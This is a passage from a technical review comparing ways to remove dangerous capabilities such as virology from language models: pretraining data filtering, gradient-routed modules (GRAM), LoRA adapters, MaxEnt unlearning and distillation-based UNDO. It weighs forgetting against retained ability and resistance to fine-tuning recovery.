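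The average core score over the five profiles hides all this. At a value of 0, the average is (0.98 + 4 × 0.87) / 5 = 0.89, but the public's model scores 0.98 and the laboratory's scores 0.87. A developer whose traffic is nearly all public might reasonably choose a low value and accept that its few specialist customers get a weaker general model. It could also keep the laboratory's module off for requests unrelated to virology, but it would then need a reliable way to sort the requests. Roland and colleagues recommend values from 0.2 to 0.5.

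### A setting that can't deepen removal

FT-LoRA has one comparable setting, the ratio of core text to domain text used to train the adapters. On Simple Stories, increasing this ratio raised core performance from 0.82 to 0.90 and lowered retained capability from 1.06 to 0.90. Training an adapter on a larger share of general text disturbs general ability less, but the adapter also learns less of its domain.

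Forget performance hardly changed, staying between about 0.69 and 0.74, and elicited forget performance stayed between 0.79 and 0.83. This is expected, because the ratio changes what goes into the adapters and can't remove anything from the base. A developer who finds that the base retains too much virology knowledge has to filter its training data more strictly.

### Strictness, and the unit of filtering

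A filtering classifier estimates the probability that each piece of text belongs to the unwanted domain, and the developer discards everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of unwanted text that the filter catches, but usually lowers precision, the share of discarded text that was unwanted. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filters across the whole range of error rates and found that filtering matched SGTM's forgetting only at perfect recall, which in practice would mean discarding useful text as well.

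The developer also chooses whether to discard whole documents or single tokens, which is the main subject of the study by Rathi and Radford. They removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their definition of medicine included virology, immunology and human physiology but left out psychiatry, public health and non-medical genetics. The choice of definition also affects how strict the filtering is, and the developer makes it before setting any threshold.

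The paper's case for filtering tokens starts with GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from the occasional scraps in its mostly English training text. If a model can learn from scraps, a document filter must either leave some of the unwanted text in or remove harmless text along with it. Both problems appeared in the paper's corpus of educational web pages. About 77% of the documents contained some medical tokens, but the document classifier flagged only 18%, so at least 59% of the documents stayed in the corpus with some medical text in them. About half the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical.

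Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents, and nobody can do it by hand at this scale. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text.

1. They had one language model describe each feature of an existing autoencoder and another pick out the medical ones, and kept about 600.
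2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above the mean).
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any positive response, so that "insert the catheter" would count as a whole and not just "catheter".
4. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens labelled in this way and ran it over the full corpus.

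The classifier reads the text in both directions because only the context shows whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.894 on held-out web pages. The document classifier, which has an easier task, scored 0.941.

Medical tokens can be filtered during training by loss masking or by removal. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens as context but gets no training signal for predicting them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but removal gives the model less to learn from.

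For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering (a compute ratio of about 0.03). Each classifier ran at the threshold that gave it the best F1 score, so the difference reflects both the unit of filtering and how much each filter caught. In a separate sweep that addresses this problem, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora with between 3% and 50% of all tokens filtered out. Token filtering kept its advantage on biology at equal medical loss across this range, so it dominates document filtering on those two objectives.

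After instruction training, the token-filtered models did slightly worse on biology, a neighbouring subject, and no worse on other sciences or the humanities. The damage to medical knowledge was obvious. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model answered contaminated food, while the loss-masked model answered bullying, peer pressure and social media.

Token removal was also the hardest to reverse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. The RMU model had started with by far the highest medical loss. Document filtering beat RMU by surprisingly little, given that filtering whole articles gave a much larger advantage in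 Shilov and colleagues' experiment. This may be because most of the documents still contained medical text.

Token filtering made a model easier to train to refuse medical questions, though one might expect a model that knows no medicine to be worse at recognising them. After refusal training, the token-filtered model declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, token filtering should make it harder to tell one medical subject from another, and they confirmed this on small models with neurology and infectious disease. Token filtering would therefore be a worse choice for a developer who wants a model to refuse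 one medical subject and discuss another.

### Stricter filters need larger models

Rathi and Radford also trained series of models, up to 521 million parameters, with loss masking at different thresholds. A stricter filter removes nearly all the medical text and a smaller share of everything else. A large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left, so as the models grew, stricter filters gave a better combination of high medical loss and low general loss. But at any given size, a stricter filter made the model worse at everything. A developer who uses one therefore needs more training compute to reach the same core performance, and with a fixed compute budget will get lower core performance.

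When the researchers deliberately corrupted their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They argue that a developer with a poor classifier can lower the threshold until it misses very little, and make up for the lost text with a larger model. That is reasonable if general text is plentiful. It is less attractive if text on the neighbouring subject is scarce. For example, a strict virology filter would also discard molecular biology text that general web text can't replace.

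The developer must also decide when to start filtering. Starting 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective than starting at the beginning. There is little reason to start late, because it saves only the compute needed to run the classifier on the early data, which is a small fraction of the compute used for training.

### The weight on what an unlearned model should keep

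In post-hoc unlearning, the main setting is the weight w on the retain loss, which the MaxEnt method balances against the entropy of the model's predictions on forget text. For the 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues searched values of w between 50 and 600 separately for each profile.

Those numbers look arbitrary, but they have a concrete meaning. Entropy can't exceed about 10.8, its value when the model guesses evenly over the whole vocabulary. If unlearning lowers the total objective, then

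rise in retain loss ≤ (gain in entropy) / w ≤ 10.8 / w.

With a weight of w = 50 on the retain text, the average loss on that text can rise by at most 0.22, and with w = 600 by at most 0.018. A higher weight protects the retain text more but leaves less room to disturb the parameters that the retain and forget texts share. The limit applies only to the average, so it doesn't rule out serious damage to a small neighbouring subject.

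A single weight treats every token of the forget text alike, and most of those tokens are ordinary English. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) argues that applying the forget loss to function words and punctuation damages general language ability without removing the targeted information. It instead gives each token its own weight between 0 and 1. Perfect labels for the tokens that carry the targeted information substantially improved the trade-off between forgetting and retaining. Such labels are rarely available, so the method estimates the weights from how strongly forgetting a token conflicts with the retain loss. This applies the reasoning behind token filtering after training.

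The learning rate matters as much as the weight. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on arithmetic and used MaxEnt to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. These are some accuracies from the paper's sweep.

| Learning rate | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
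| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 0.00006 | 86.0% | 12.8% |
| 0.00007 | 83.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.00008 | 80.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.00009 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.0003 | 4.5% | 1.5% |

The first 74 points of forgetting lower the score on the arithmetic worth keeping by 1.5 points, and the next 11.5 lower it by another 6.5. At the highest rate in the table, the model can hardly do any arithmetic, but a developer who looked only at the last column would not notice this.

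Gradient difference, which raises the loss on forget text while lowering it on retain text, had a far more abrupt effect. The model still got 83% of multiplication and division problems right at a learning rate of 0.000007, but only 1.5% at 0.000008. A sweep over widely spaced learning rates could easily miss the useful range.

### Paying for durability with compute

None of these settings makes unlearning durable, and another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the cause is more fundamental than the choice of objective. They trained a small model that knew English and Korean to imitate one that had never learned Korean, until the two gave nearly the same outputs. When they then fine-tuned both on Korean, the imitator relearned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never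 learned it. How easily a capability returns therefore depends on the weights a model started from as well as on its outputs.

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another, called the teacher. The finding suggests suppressing the capability with ordinary unlearning, then distilling the result into a fresh network. The fresh network copies the teacher's behaviour but not the dormant knowledge in the teacher's weights. This worked with gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU, although the result depended on the quality of the unlearning. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher scored 62% on the operations to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, worse than the MaxEnt teacher's scores, and its distilled model was less durable.

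Starting from a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

(1 − α) × (unlearned weights) + α × β × (random noise),

and then distils until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's retain performance, or has gone through the pretraining data once. The setting α runs from 0, which leaves the unlearned model as it was, towards 1, which replaces it with noise. The noise scale β mattered much less.

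More damage brought more durability and took longer to repair. For Korean, the relation was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, durability improved little until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as durable as retraining with perfect filtering and took 60% to 80% of the compute. The attacks were fairly demanding, since the model was fine-tuned for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and only the worst result counted.

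The saving in compute is smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, and each distillation step also needs a prediction from the teacher. That adds about a third, which raises the compute for each profile from 60–80% of a full training run to 80–107%. The developer also has to train the original model first, so five profiles take the compute of about five to six full runs, against five for filtering.

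UNDO's main advantage is that it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering needs them for all of it. It also suits a developer who already plans to distil the model to make it cheaper to serve, since unlearning first adds very little to the cost.

UNDO's results were weaker on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied it with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and tested the model on WMDP. The model resisted relearning better than it did with unlearning alone, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. The researchers think they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining used. This explanation is plausible but has yet to be shown at that scale.

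### Switching a module partly on

Every setting so far requires new training. GRAM also has one that the developer can change between one request and the next, because a module can be partly on. Roland and colleagues multiplied the output of a single module by a weight t between 0 and 1,

output = core(h) + t × module(h),

and measured the 800-million-parameter model at different values of t. As t rose, the compute ratio in the module's domain climbed steadily from its removed level to about 1, while core performance stayed flat. With the virology module fully on, the ratio on virology was about 0.98. FT-LoRA's adapters behaved in the same way and reached about 0.95.

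The flat core score probably depends on earlier choices. In the Simple Stories sweep, fully turning on a module that had never trained on core text lowered the core score by 0.11. A developer who wants this kind of control should therefore not set core robustness to 0.

Partial access might suit a customer with a limited need for virology, such as a medical publisher. But t scales the whole module, so it can't select safe facts over dangerous ones. Roland and colleagues measured prediction loss, and a model halfway between two losses might answer easy questions well and hard ones badly, or answer everything unreliably. A developer should test the model on actual questions at the chosen value of t before selling it as a tier. The setting also offers no protection if the customer holds the weights, because anyone who can change t can set it to 1.

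### Running a sweep and reporting it

To sweep a setting, a developer trains a model with the method at each of several values, keeps everything else fixed and scores each model on every objective. The range should include the extremes, even if nobody would deploy them. For example, the setting's effect is clearer from the failure of core robustness at 1 than from the flat middle of the range. Values should be closer together where a score changes quickly, as with gradient difference.

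The sweep should include the fine-tuning attack. Lee and colleagues chose their unlearning rates by the scores before any attack, which is a sensible way to find a good teacher for distillation. But for a model that will be released directly, the rate with the best forget score before the attack may not have the best score after it.

Settings can also interact. Roland and colleagues held core robustness at 0.5 while varying auxiliary spread, and held auxiliary spread at 0.3 while varying core robustness. The dual-use model used 0.5 for spread and 0.2 for robustness, a combination that neither sweep includes. A full grid would have taken a lot of compute, but a few extra runs around the chosen combination would reveal a bad interaction. These runs should use new random seeds, because the best result from many runs is usually partly due to luck.

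The most useful report has a plot of retain against forget with one labelled point for each value of the setting, a second plot of retain against elicited forget, and a separate list of each profile's core score. The plots also show which values nobody should choose. When Lee and colleagues removed Korean with MaxEnt, the lowest learning rate gave an English loss of 4.944 and a Korean loss of 11.33, and doubling the rate gave 4.940 and 11.70. The lowest rate was therefore slightly worse at both keeping English and forgetting Korean.

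## Comparing methods when none is best at everything

A developer can rule out dominated methods without first deciding how much each objective matters, because another method is at least as good on every objective. The methods that no other method dominates make up the Pareto frontier. Switching from one method on the frontier to another improves performance on some objectives but worsens it on others.

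### Six methods on Simple Stories

Roland and colleagues compared six methods on Simple Stories. The table gives the average compute ratios over the five profiles, with 90% margins of error. Higher is better for core and retain, and lower is better for the other two.

| Score | Filtering | GRAM | FT-Full | FT-LoRA | MaxEnt | DEMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.961 ± 0.015 | 0.938 ± 0.029 | 0.874 ± 0.013 | 0.841 ± 0.023 | 0.961 ± 0.066 | 0.248 ± 0.030 |
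| Retain | 0.962 ± 0.024 | 0.952 ± 0.030 | 1.029 ± 0.011 | 0.928 ± 0.033 | 0.934 ± 0.078 | 0.183 ± 0.085 |
| Forget | 0.780 ± 0.009 | 0.766 ± 0.017 | 0.722 ± 0.007 | 0.692 ± 0.021 | 0.840 ± 0.061 | 0.257 ± 0.031 |
| Elicited forget | 0.870 ± 0.012 | 0.855 ± 0.024 | 0.806 ± 0.011 | 0.774 ± 0.021 | 0.983 ± 0.051 | 0.302 ± 0.040 |

On these four scores alone, filtering dominates MaxEnt, since the two tie on core and filtering is better on the rest. No other method in the table dominates another. FT-Full has the best retain score but a weaker core score than filtering, GRAM or MaxEnt. FT-LoRA is better than FT-Full on both forget scores but worse on core and retain. GRAM is slightly worse than filtering on core and retain and slightly better on forgetting.

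If training compute is added as a fifth objective, filtering no longer dominates MaxEnt, because it needs far more compute. All six methods are then on the frontier, so dominance doesn't narrow the choice. Including stored parameters doesn't change this, although it counts against FT-Full, which needs a full copy of the model for every profile. But a developer who wants only one profile needs only one filtered model, and filtering then dominates MaxEnt again if the average scores hold for that profile.

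### Gaps within the margin of error

If two methods' scores have margins of error a and b, a slightly cautious estimate of the margin for the gap between them is √(a² + b²). For example, filtering's core score is 0.023 higher than GRAM's, and the margin for that gap is √(0.015² + 0.029²) = 0.033. The gap is smaller than its margin, so the experiment can't establish which method has the better core score. The next table gives each method's score minus filtering's, with a dagger marking gaps within their margin.

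| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Elicited forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | −0.023† | −0.010† | −0.014† | −0.015† |
| FT-Full | −0.087 | +0.067 | −0.058 | −0.064 |
| FT-LoRA | −0.120 | −0.034† | −0.088 | −0.096 |
| MaxEnt | 0.000† | −0.028† | +0.060† | +0.113 |
| DEMix | −0.713 | −0.779 | −0.523 | −0.568 |

All four of GRAM's gaps are within the margin. GRAM may not equal filtering, since its core performance could be as much as 0.056 lower. But it would be a mistake to choose between the two methods on these scores when one takes five times as much training as the other.

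Filtering's dominance over MaxEnt is fragile because it depends on an exact tie in core performance, and MaxEnt's core score has a margin of 0.066. If someone repeated the experiment, MaxEnt would score higher on core about half the time, and filtering would then no longer dominate it. There would still be a reason to prefer filtering, because its lead of 0.113 after fine-tuning is about twice the margin. A strict test of dominance counts a tiny difference on one objective as much as a large difference on another, so a developer should always look at the sizes of the gaps too.

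### DEMix and the problem with low forget scores

DEMix has by far the lowest forget scores, so no other method in the table can dominate it. But it is not useful, because its experts (separate MLPs for each domain) are all the same size and work one at a time, with no core MLP to build on.

Roland and colleagues blame the imbalance in the data. Each removable topic accounts for only about 2% of the stories, and its expert has to learn basic storytelling from those stories alone. The sample outputs fit this explanation. Given an opening about a boy with ten minutes left before a fireworks display, the deadline expert repeated that time was running out. The alien expert's output included an alien but was in badly broken English.

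This explains the retain score of 0.18 better than it explains the core score of 0.25, since the core expert trained on 44 of the 48 topics. The core expert may have been too small because all the experts were the same size, but that is a guess. DEMix might do much better on domains with similar amounts of text. Roland and colleagues left it out of their dual-use experiment, where the amounts of text are far more unequal.

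A network with random weights would also be on the frontier, because it would have even lower forget scores than DEMix and need no training. Dominance can't exclude a model that is best on one measure, even if it is bad on nearly all the others, and a model that is bad at every task can easily have the best forget score.

### Adding the scores up

An obvious alternative is to combine the scores into a single total, such as

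core + retain − elicited forget.

This leaves out the forget score before fine-tuning because an attacker gets the performance measured after fine-tuning. The table shows the totals with equal weights, with the core score counted twice, and with the elicited forget score counted three times.

| Method | Equal weights | Core × 2 | Elicited forget × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Full | 1.097 | 1.971 | −0.515 |
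| Filtering | 1.053 | 2.014 | −0.687 |
| GRAM | 1.035 | 1.973 | −0.675 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.995 | 1.836 | −0.553 |
| MaxEnt | 0.912 | 1.873 | −1.054 |
| DEMix | 0.129 | 0.377 | −0.475 |

FT-Full has the highest total when all scores count equally. Filtering overtakes it once core counts about 1.5 times as much as the other scores, and DEMix takes the lead once elicited forget counts about 2.9 times as much. These weightings are all plausible. For example, a developer about to publish a model's weights could easily decide that resistance to fine-tuning matters three times as much as anything else, and DEMix would then have the highest total even though it can barely write a story.

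A total score lets a good result on one objective make up for any failure on another, but in a real product some failures are too severe to offset. If the model offered to the public can't do ordinary work, nobody will use it, so its lack of virology knowledge has no benefit.

Another, less obvious fault of totals is that no choice of weights makes GRAM the winner on these four scores. Averaging the scores of filtering and FT-Full, weighted 74% to 26%, gives 0.938 for core, 0.979 for retain, 0.765 for forget and 0.853 for elicited forget. That is at least as good as GRAM on every score, so whatever the weights, either filtering or FT-Full has a total at least as high as GRAM's. But nobody can deploy an average of two methods, and GRAM is the only one of the three that needs just one training run and one stored model. The total leaves out this advantage unless the developer also weights cost,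 and then the winner depends on how many points of core performance a training run is worth.

### Requirements before rankings

A developer can avoid most of this by setting minimum requirements first and ranking only the methods that meet them. Suppose the public's model needs a core score of at least 0.90 and an elicited forget score of at most 0.90, which is slightly worse than filtering's score. DEMix, FT-LoRA and FT-Full fail the core requirement, and MaxEnt fails the elicited forget requirement. Filtering and GRAM meet both, even at the unfavourable end of their margins of error. Their scores are too close to rank, so the developer can choose between them on cost, which favours GRAM when there are five profiles.

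A company that mainly serves specialists might accept a core score of 0.85 and care most about retained capability. FT-Full then passes too and is clearly the best of the three on retain, though the company would have to pay for a separate copy of the model for each profile. FT-LoRA scores 0.841 with a margin of 0.023, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it meets the requirement. It would be better to do more training runs than to reject it.

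The developer should set the requirements before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is easy to choose a threshold that a favourite method meets. A threshold of 0.9 also rejects a score of 0.899 but accepts 0.901, so it helps to move each threshold slightly and check whether the shortlist changes.

Requirements for forgetting should be set relative to filtering and separately for each domain. Roland and colleagues report the scores for each topic when the developer removes all four topics.

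| Method | Core | Deadlines | Aliens | Bygone eras | Cultural traditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.946 | 0.637 | 0.689 | 0.899 | 0.844 |
| GRAM | 0.940 | 0.612 | 0.691 | 0.903 | 0.851 |

A flat limit of 0.80 would reject both methods because of the last two topics, although the filtered model never saw a story labelled with either. It would also accept a score of 0.80 on deadlines, which is a serious failure when filtering gets 0.64. A sensible rule would let a method's score on each topic exceed filtering's by at most, say, 0.03, and GRAM meets that limit on all four topics.

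This table also shows that GRAM's core score is almost level with filtering's in the profile most people would use. Filtering's advantage comes mainly from the other four profiles, where its core score rises to between 0.952 and 0.976, probably because the extra topic provides more stories to learn from. GRAM's core score is about 0.94 in every profile.

### The same comparison with dual-use domains

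The results for the 800-million-parameter models look rather different. The paper shows them only as bars, but Roland and colleagues give the numbers for four of the methods on the project's web page.

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Elicited forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 ± 0.047 | 0.824 ± 0.085 | 0.530 ± 0.009 | 0.578 ± 0.012 |
| GRAM | 0.959 ± 0.042 | 0.965 ± 0.024 | 0.543 ± 0.007 | 0.630 ± 0.021 |
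| FT-LoRA | 0.947 ± 0.052 | 0.979 ± 0.026 | 0.514 ± 0.009 | 0.560 ± 0.009 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 ± 0.168 | 1.006 ± 0.063 | 0.459 ± 0.145 | 0.906 ± 0.075 |

FT-Full performed about as well as GRAM and FT-LoRA, according to the paper, but needs five stored models.

GRAM and FT-LoRA both perform nearly as well as filtering and use a fifth of the training. MaxEnt has the lowest forget score and the highest retain score, which now puts it on the frontier for these four scores, but fine-tuning reverses most of its forgetting. A requirement on elicited forget performance therefore excludes it here, as it did on Simple Stories.

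Forget scores are much lower than in the first experiment, even for filtering, because a model learns less about virology or nuclear physics from general web pages and code than it learns about aliens from other children's stories. Scores still differ widely between topics. With only the virology module on, GRAM's average is 0.49, but it scores 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity.

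FT-LoRA's core score rose from 0.84 on Simple Stories to 0.95 in the dual-use experiment, and most of the increase is probably because fine-tuning took a smaller share of the training budget. On Simple Stories, the removable topics make up about 8% of the text, and fine-tuning used two batches of core text for every batch of special text. This took about a quarter of the budget, leaving three quarters for the base model. In the dual-use experiment, the special domains make up 1% of the text, and fine-tuning took only about 2.5% of the budget. FT-LoRA is therefore a much better choice when the removable domains are small.

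In this experiment, FT-LoRA comes close to dominating GRAM. It is better on retain, forget and elicited forget, while GRAM leads only on core, by 0.012, which is within the margin of 0.067 for that gap. The two gaps that exceed their margins, 0.029 on forget and 0.070 on elicited forget, both favour FT-LoRA. Both methods use the same training compute and number of parameters, and LoRA is a standard technique that most teams already know. A developer who needs only these five profiles and has good labels would have little reason to choose GRAM.

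GRAM's weaker result after fine-tuning probably comes from its settings. In the dual-use run, its score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.048 for filtering and 0.046 for FT-LoRA, whereas on Simple Stories it rose no more than filtering's. The dual-use run used a higher auxiliary spread, which gave the core more chance to learn about the removed domains. FT-LoRA's base model never trains on text from those domains. GRAM is still far closer to filtering than to MaxEnt.

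### Filtering's low retain score

Filtering's retain score in the table is 0.824, well below the other methods. This is surprising, because a model trained on virology papers should be good at virology. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four domains, since what it learns in one can help in another. That may be part of the reason, but it can't explain why FT-LoRA scores 0.979, because each of its adapters trains on a single domain and its base model trains on none of them.

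Differences in training may matter more. GRAM was trained on extra special-domain text to make up for its uniform batches, which also lower an ordinary model's retain score. The filtered models appear to have been trained with uniform batches too, but without the extra text. FT-LoRA's adapters train on their domain in a concentrated phase at the end, which may itself be an advantage. So it would be unwise to conclude that filtering produces weaker specialists.

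Another experiment suggests that the training method matters more than the kind of module. Using models of 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM with LoRA adapters as its modules, and fine-tuned small MLPs onto a frozen base. Within either training method, changing the kind of module made little difference. Changing the training method made a larger difference.

### An independent benchmark of unlearning

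The best way to check whether these tradeoffs are peculiar to one set of experiments is to look at work by other people. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, tested six post-hoc unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to forget facts about the real world or about the Harry Potter books. For each type of question, the researchers measured

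forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before).

They measured usefulness by how much of the original model's score remained on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They also tried to recover the forgotten facts in several ways, and counted a forgetting method as robust if even the most successful attempt recovered little.

No method did well on all three measures. PALU flattens the model's most likely predictions at a few sensitive points in the text. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it had a forget quality of 93.0% and a robustness of 87.1%, but the model kept only 49.9% of its reasoning score. With RMU, the model kept 99.2% of its reasoning score, but forget quality was low and the forgetting was easy to reverse. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to memorise the forget text, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.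 Its results fell between those of PALU and RMU.

The 93.0% may be unreliable because it conflicts with the paper's own detailed results. These cover direct questions and six types of indirect question, such as asking for the continent where someone held citizenship when the model is supposed to have forgotten the country. PALU's forget quality with Llama did not exceed 80.6% on any of the seven types, and on one type the model became more accurate after unlearning. The table gives the average over the seven types.

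| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 71% | 36% | 27% |
| NPO | 51% | 28% | 51% |
| Task vector | 50% | 53% | 60% |
| PALU | 37% | 65% | 35% |
| RMU | 46% | 21% | 41% |
| Attention shifting | 14% | 51% | 23% |

By these averages, PALU caused less forgetting than RMU on Llama, so the paper's main example is doubtful. The example fits Qwen3-14B better, where PALU caused the most forgetting and RMU the least. The table equally supports the conclusion that a ranking from one model is a poor guide to another, since a different method does best on each of the three models.

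The benchmark also tests each method at only one setting per model. Qian and colleagues tuned the settings for each combination, looking for meaningful forgetting without catastrophic damage. A gentler version of PALU might have kept much more of the model's reasoning and forgotten somewhat less. To show that no method can do well on all three measures, they would have had to test each method at a range of settings and compare the resulting curves. They call the tradeoff an "impossible triangle", which is too strong a term for results with only six data points per model, though they also describe it as empirical.

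### How much the claim of no dominance rests on

Roland and colleagues conclude that no method of capability control is best at everything. Qian and colleagues independently support part of this claim, because their benchmark shows similar tradeoffs with different models, different tasks and mostly different methods. But it covers only post-hoc unlearning of facts, not filtering, model branching or gradient routing. Most of the evidence comparing these families comes from one connected group of researchers. Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM removed biology knowledge more thoroughly than filtering but also lost some general knowledge. Lee and colleagues studied distillation after unlearning. Each team included two of the people who worked on GRAM.

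The shared authorship is a reason for caution, especially since the researchers tuned the methods they compared with their own. Their published results don't look slanted, though, because they include a close competitor that beats GRAM on three of the four dual-use scores. In an earlier conference abstract, Roland and colleagues claimed that their method, then called GR-MoE, preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the later paper's main comparison, the two are about equal, and the project page describes LoRA as a strong competitor when its data mix is optimised. Better tuning may well have closed the gap, and if so, it could also change the scores of other methods in these tables.

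The tuning was also uneven. The researchers searched for MaxEnt's best settings separately for every profile, but on Simple Stories they used a fixed ratio of core to special text for FT-LoRA, although its core score depends on that ratio. MaxEnt is the only post-hoc method in the comparison, so we can't tell from its scores how RMU or unlearning followed by distillation would have done.

Then there is the choice of objectives. The more of them a comparison includes, the less likely it is that any method dominates another. If two methods were equally likely to win on each objective, independently of the rest, the chance that one dominates the other would be

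2 × (1/2)^k

for k objectives. This is 1 in 8 for four objectives and 1 in 128 for eight. Six methods form 15 pairs, so one would expect about two cases of dominance with four objectives and hardly any with eight. Real objectives aren't independent, but it is still no surprise that nothing dominates on the full list of eight. Almost any simple method can claim a lead on one of the eight, implementation complexity.

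The claim is therefore very likely true but not very informative. The sizes of the tradeoffs are more useful to a developer, but Roland and colleagues measured them only in small models, and their two main comparisons assume that every text is labelled correctly. They acknowledge that the dual-use experiment also favours FT-LoRA, because a small adapter has enough room for 40 million tokens of text but might not have enough for a much larger domain.

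## How missing labels, combined capabilities and model size change the comparison

When labels are complete and each customer needs only one special capability, FT-LoRA does about as well as GRAM and is easier to build. GRAM does better when many labels are missing or a customer needs several capabilities at once. Model size affects all the methods in much the same way.

### Training with half the labels

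To test how missing labels affect the methods, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on the dual-use data and hid half of the labels. For models of this size, the core has about 8 billion tokens and each special domain about 20 million, so roughly 10 million tokens of virology had no label.

Filtering can only remove texts that have been identified, so the filtered model trained on every unlabelled text as core data, including half of the virology papers. FT-LoRA's base model did the same. For a batch with no label, GRAM instead uses the core and all four modules in the forward pass and updates all of them.

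With every special domain switched off, GRAM had a forget score of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and FT-LoRA. But its general ability was slightly lower, with a core score of 0.96 against 0.99.

A filter that misses half of its target has much less than half the effect of a complete one, because loss falls more and more slowly with training. A model learns far more from the first 10 million tokens on a subject than from the next 10 million. With complete labels and 800 million parameters, filtering had a forget score of 0.53. If a complete filter would do about as well at 400 million parameters, it would lower the score from 1 to about 0.53. The filter with half the labels achieved only a third of that drop, while GRAM achieved about 85% of it.

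Roland and colleagues had to change GRAM's architecture to get this result. They shrank each module from about 10% of the baseline MLP's width to 1.25%, and the core to 95%, so that the network with every module on was the same size as the baseline. They also scored only the public version, which has every module off. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a virology module an eighth of the usual size would be good enough for the vaccine laboratory. The unlabelled papers also trained that module alongside the other three, while the laboratory would use it alone.

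There is some reason to worry about this, because Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM's best settings for removal produced a poor specialist. Before they deleted the reserved parameters, their Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so a vetted biologist would have gained little from it. They then reserved 256 hidden units per layer instead of 64, and also let biology text update the embeddings and the MLPs' output matrices. These changes cut the penalty before deletion to 30%. After deletion it was 88%, somewhat short of the 95% that filtering achieved. The new settings improved retained capability but weakened removal, much as raising GRAM's auxiliary spread does.

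### How a module absorbs unlabelled text

The proposed explanation for GRAM's advantage is an effect that Cloud and colleagues named absorption. Once the virology module has trained on some labelled papers, it responds more strongly to virology than any other part of the network does. An unlabelled virology paper therefore mostly updates the module. This makes the module more specialised, so it receives an even larger share of the updates from the next paper.

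Shilov and colleagues studied absorption in models trained on children's stories, with 466 million tokens in English and 718 million in a Spanish translation of the same stories. They treated Spanish as the capability to remove. In each layer of their largest model, which had 64 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. They then moved part of the Spanish text into the unlabelled data, where it could update every parameter.

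To measure how much Spanish the rest of the network learned, they also trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve relating Spanish tokens to Spanish loss, from which they calculated

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run).

When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After its reserved parameters were deleted, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns as much from a missed text as it would in ordinary training.

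These figures are probably somewhat too low, because Shilov and colleagues measured leakage without their usual repair of badly predicted words. Some of the Spanish loss may therefore be superficial.

Spanish is also an unusually easy capability to isolate. It has its own vocabulary, while virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology. Spanish also makes up 61% of the corpus, so even with 20% unlabelled, the reserved parameters had 574 million labelled tokens to specialise on, compared with 10 million for a virology module in the GRAM experiment.

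The gradients provide more direct evidence for absorption. Shilov and colleagues took a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, switched off all masking, and measured how strongly each test story would update each group of parameters relative to the size of those parameters. Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved parameters, and English stories mainly updated the others. But the unreserved parameters received updates of almost the same size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but nobody has tested this yet. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether absorption explains GRAM either.

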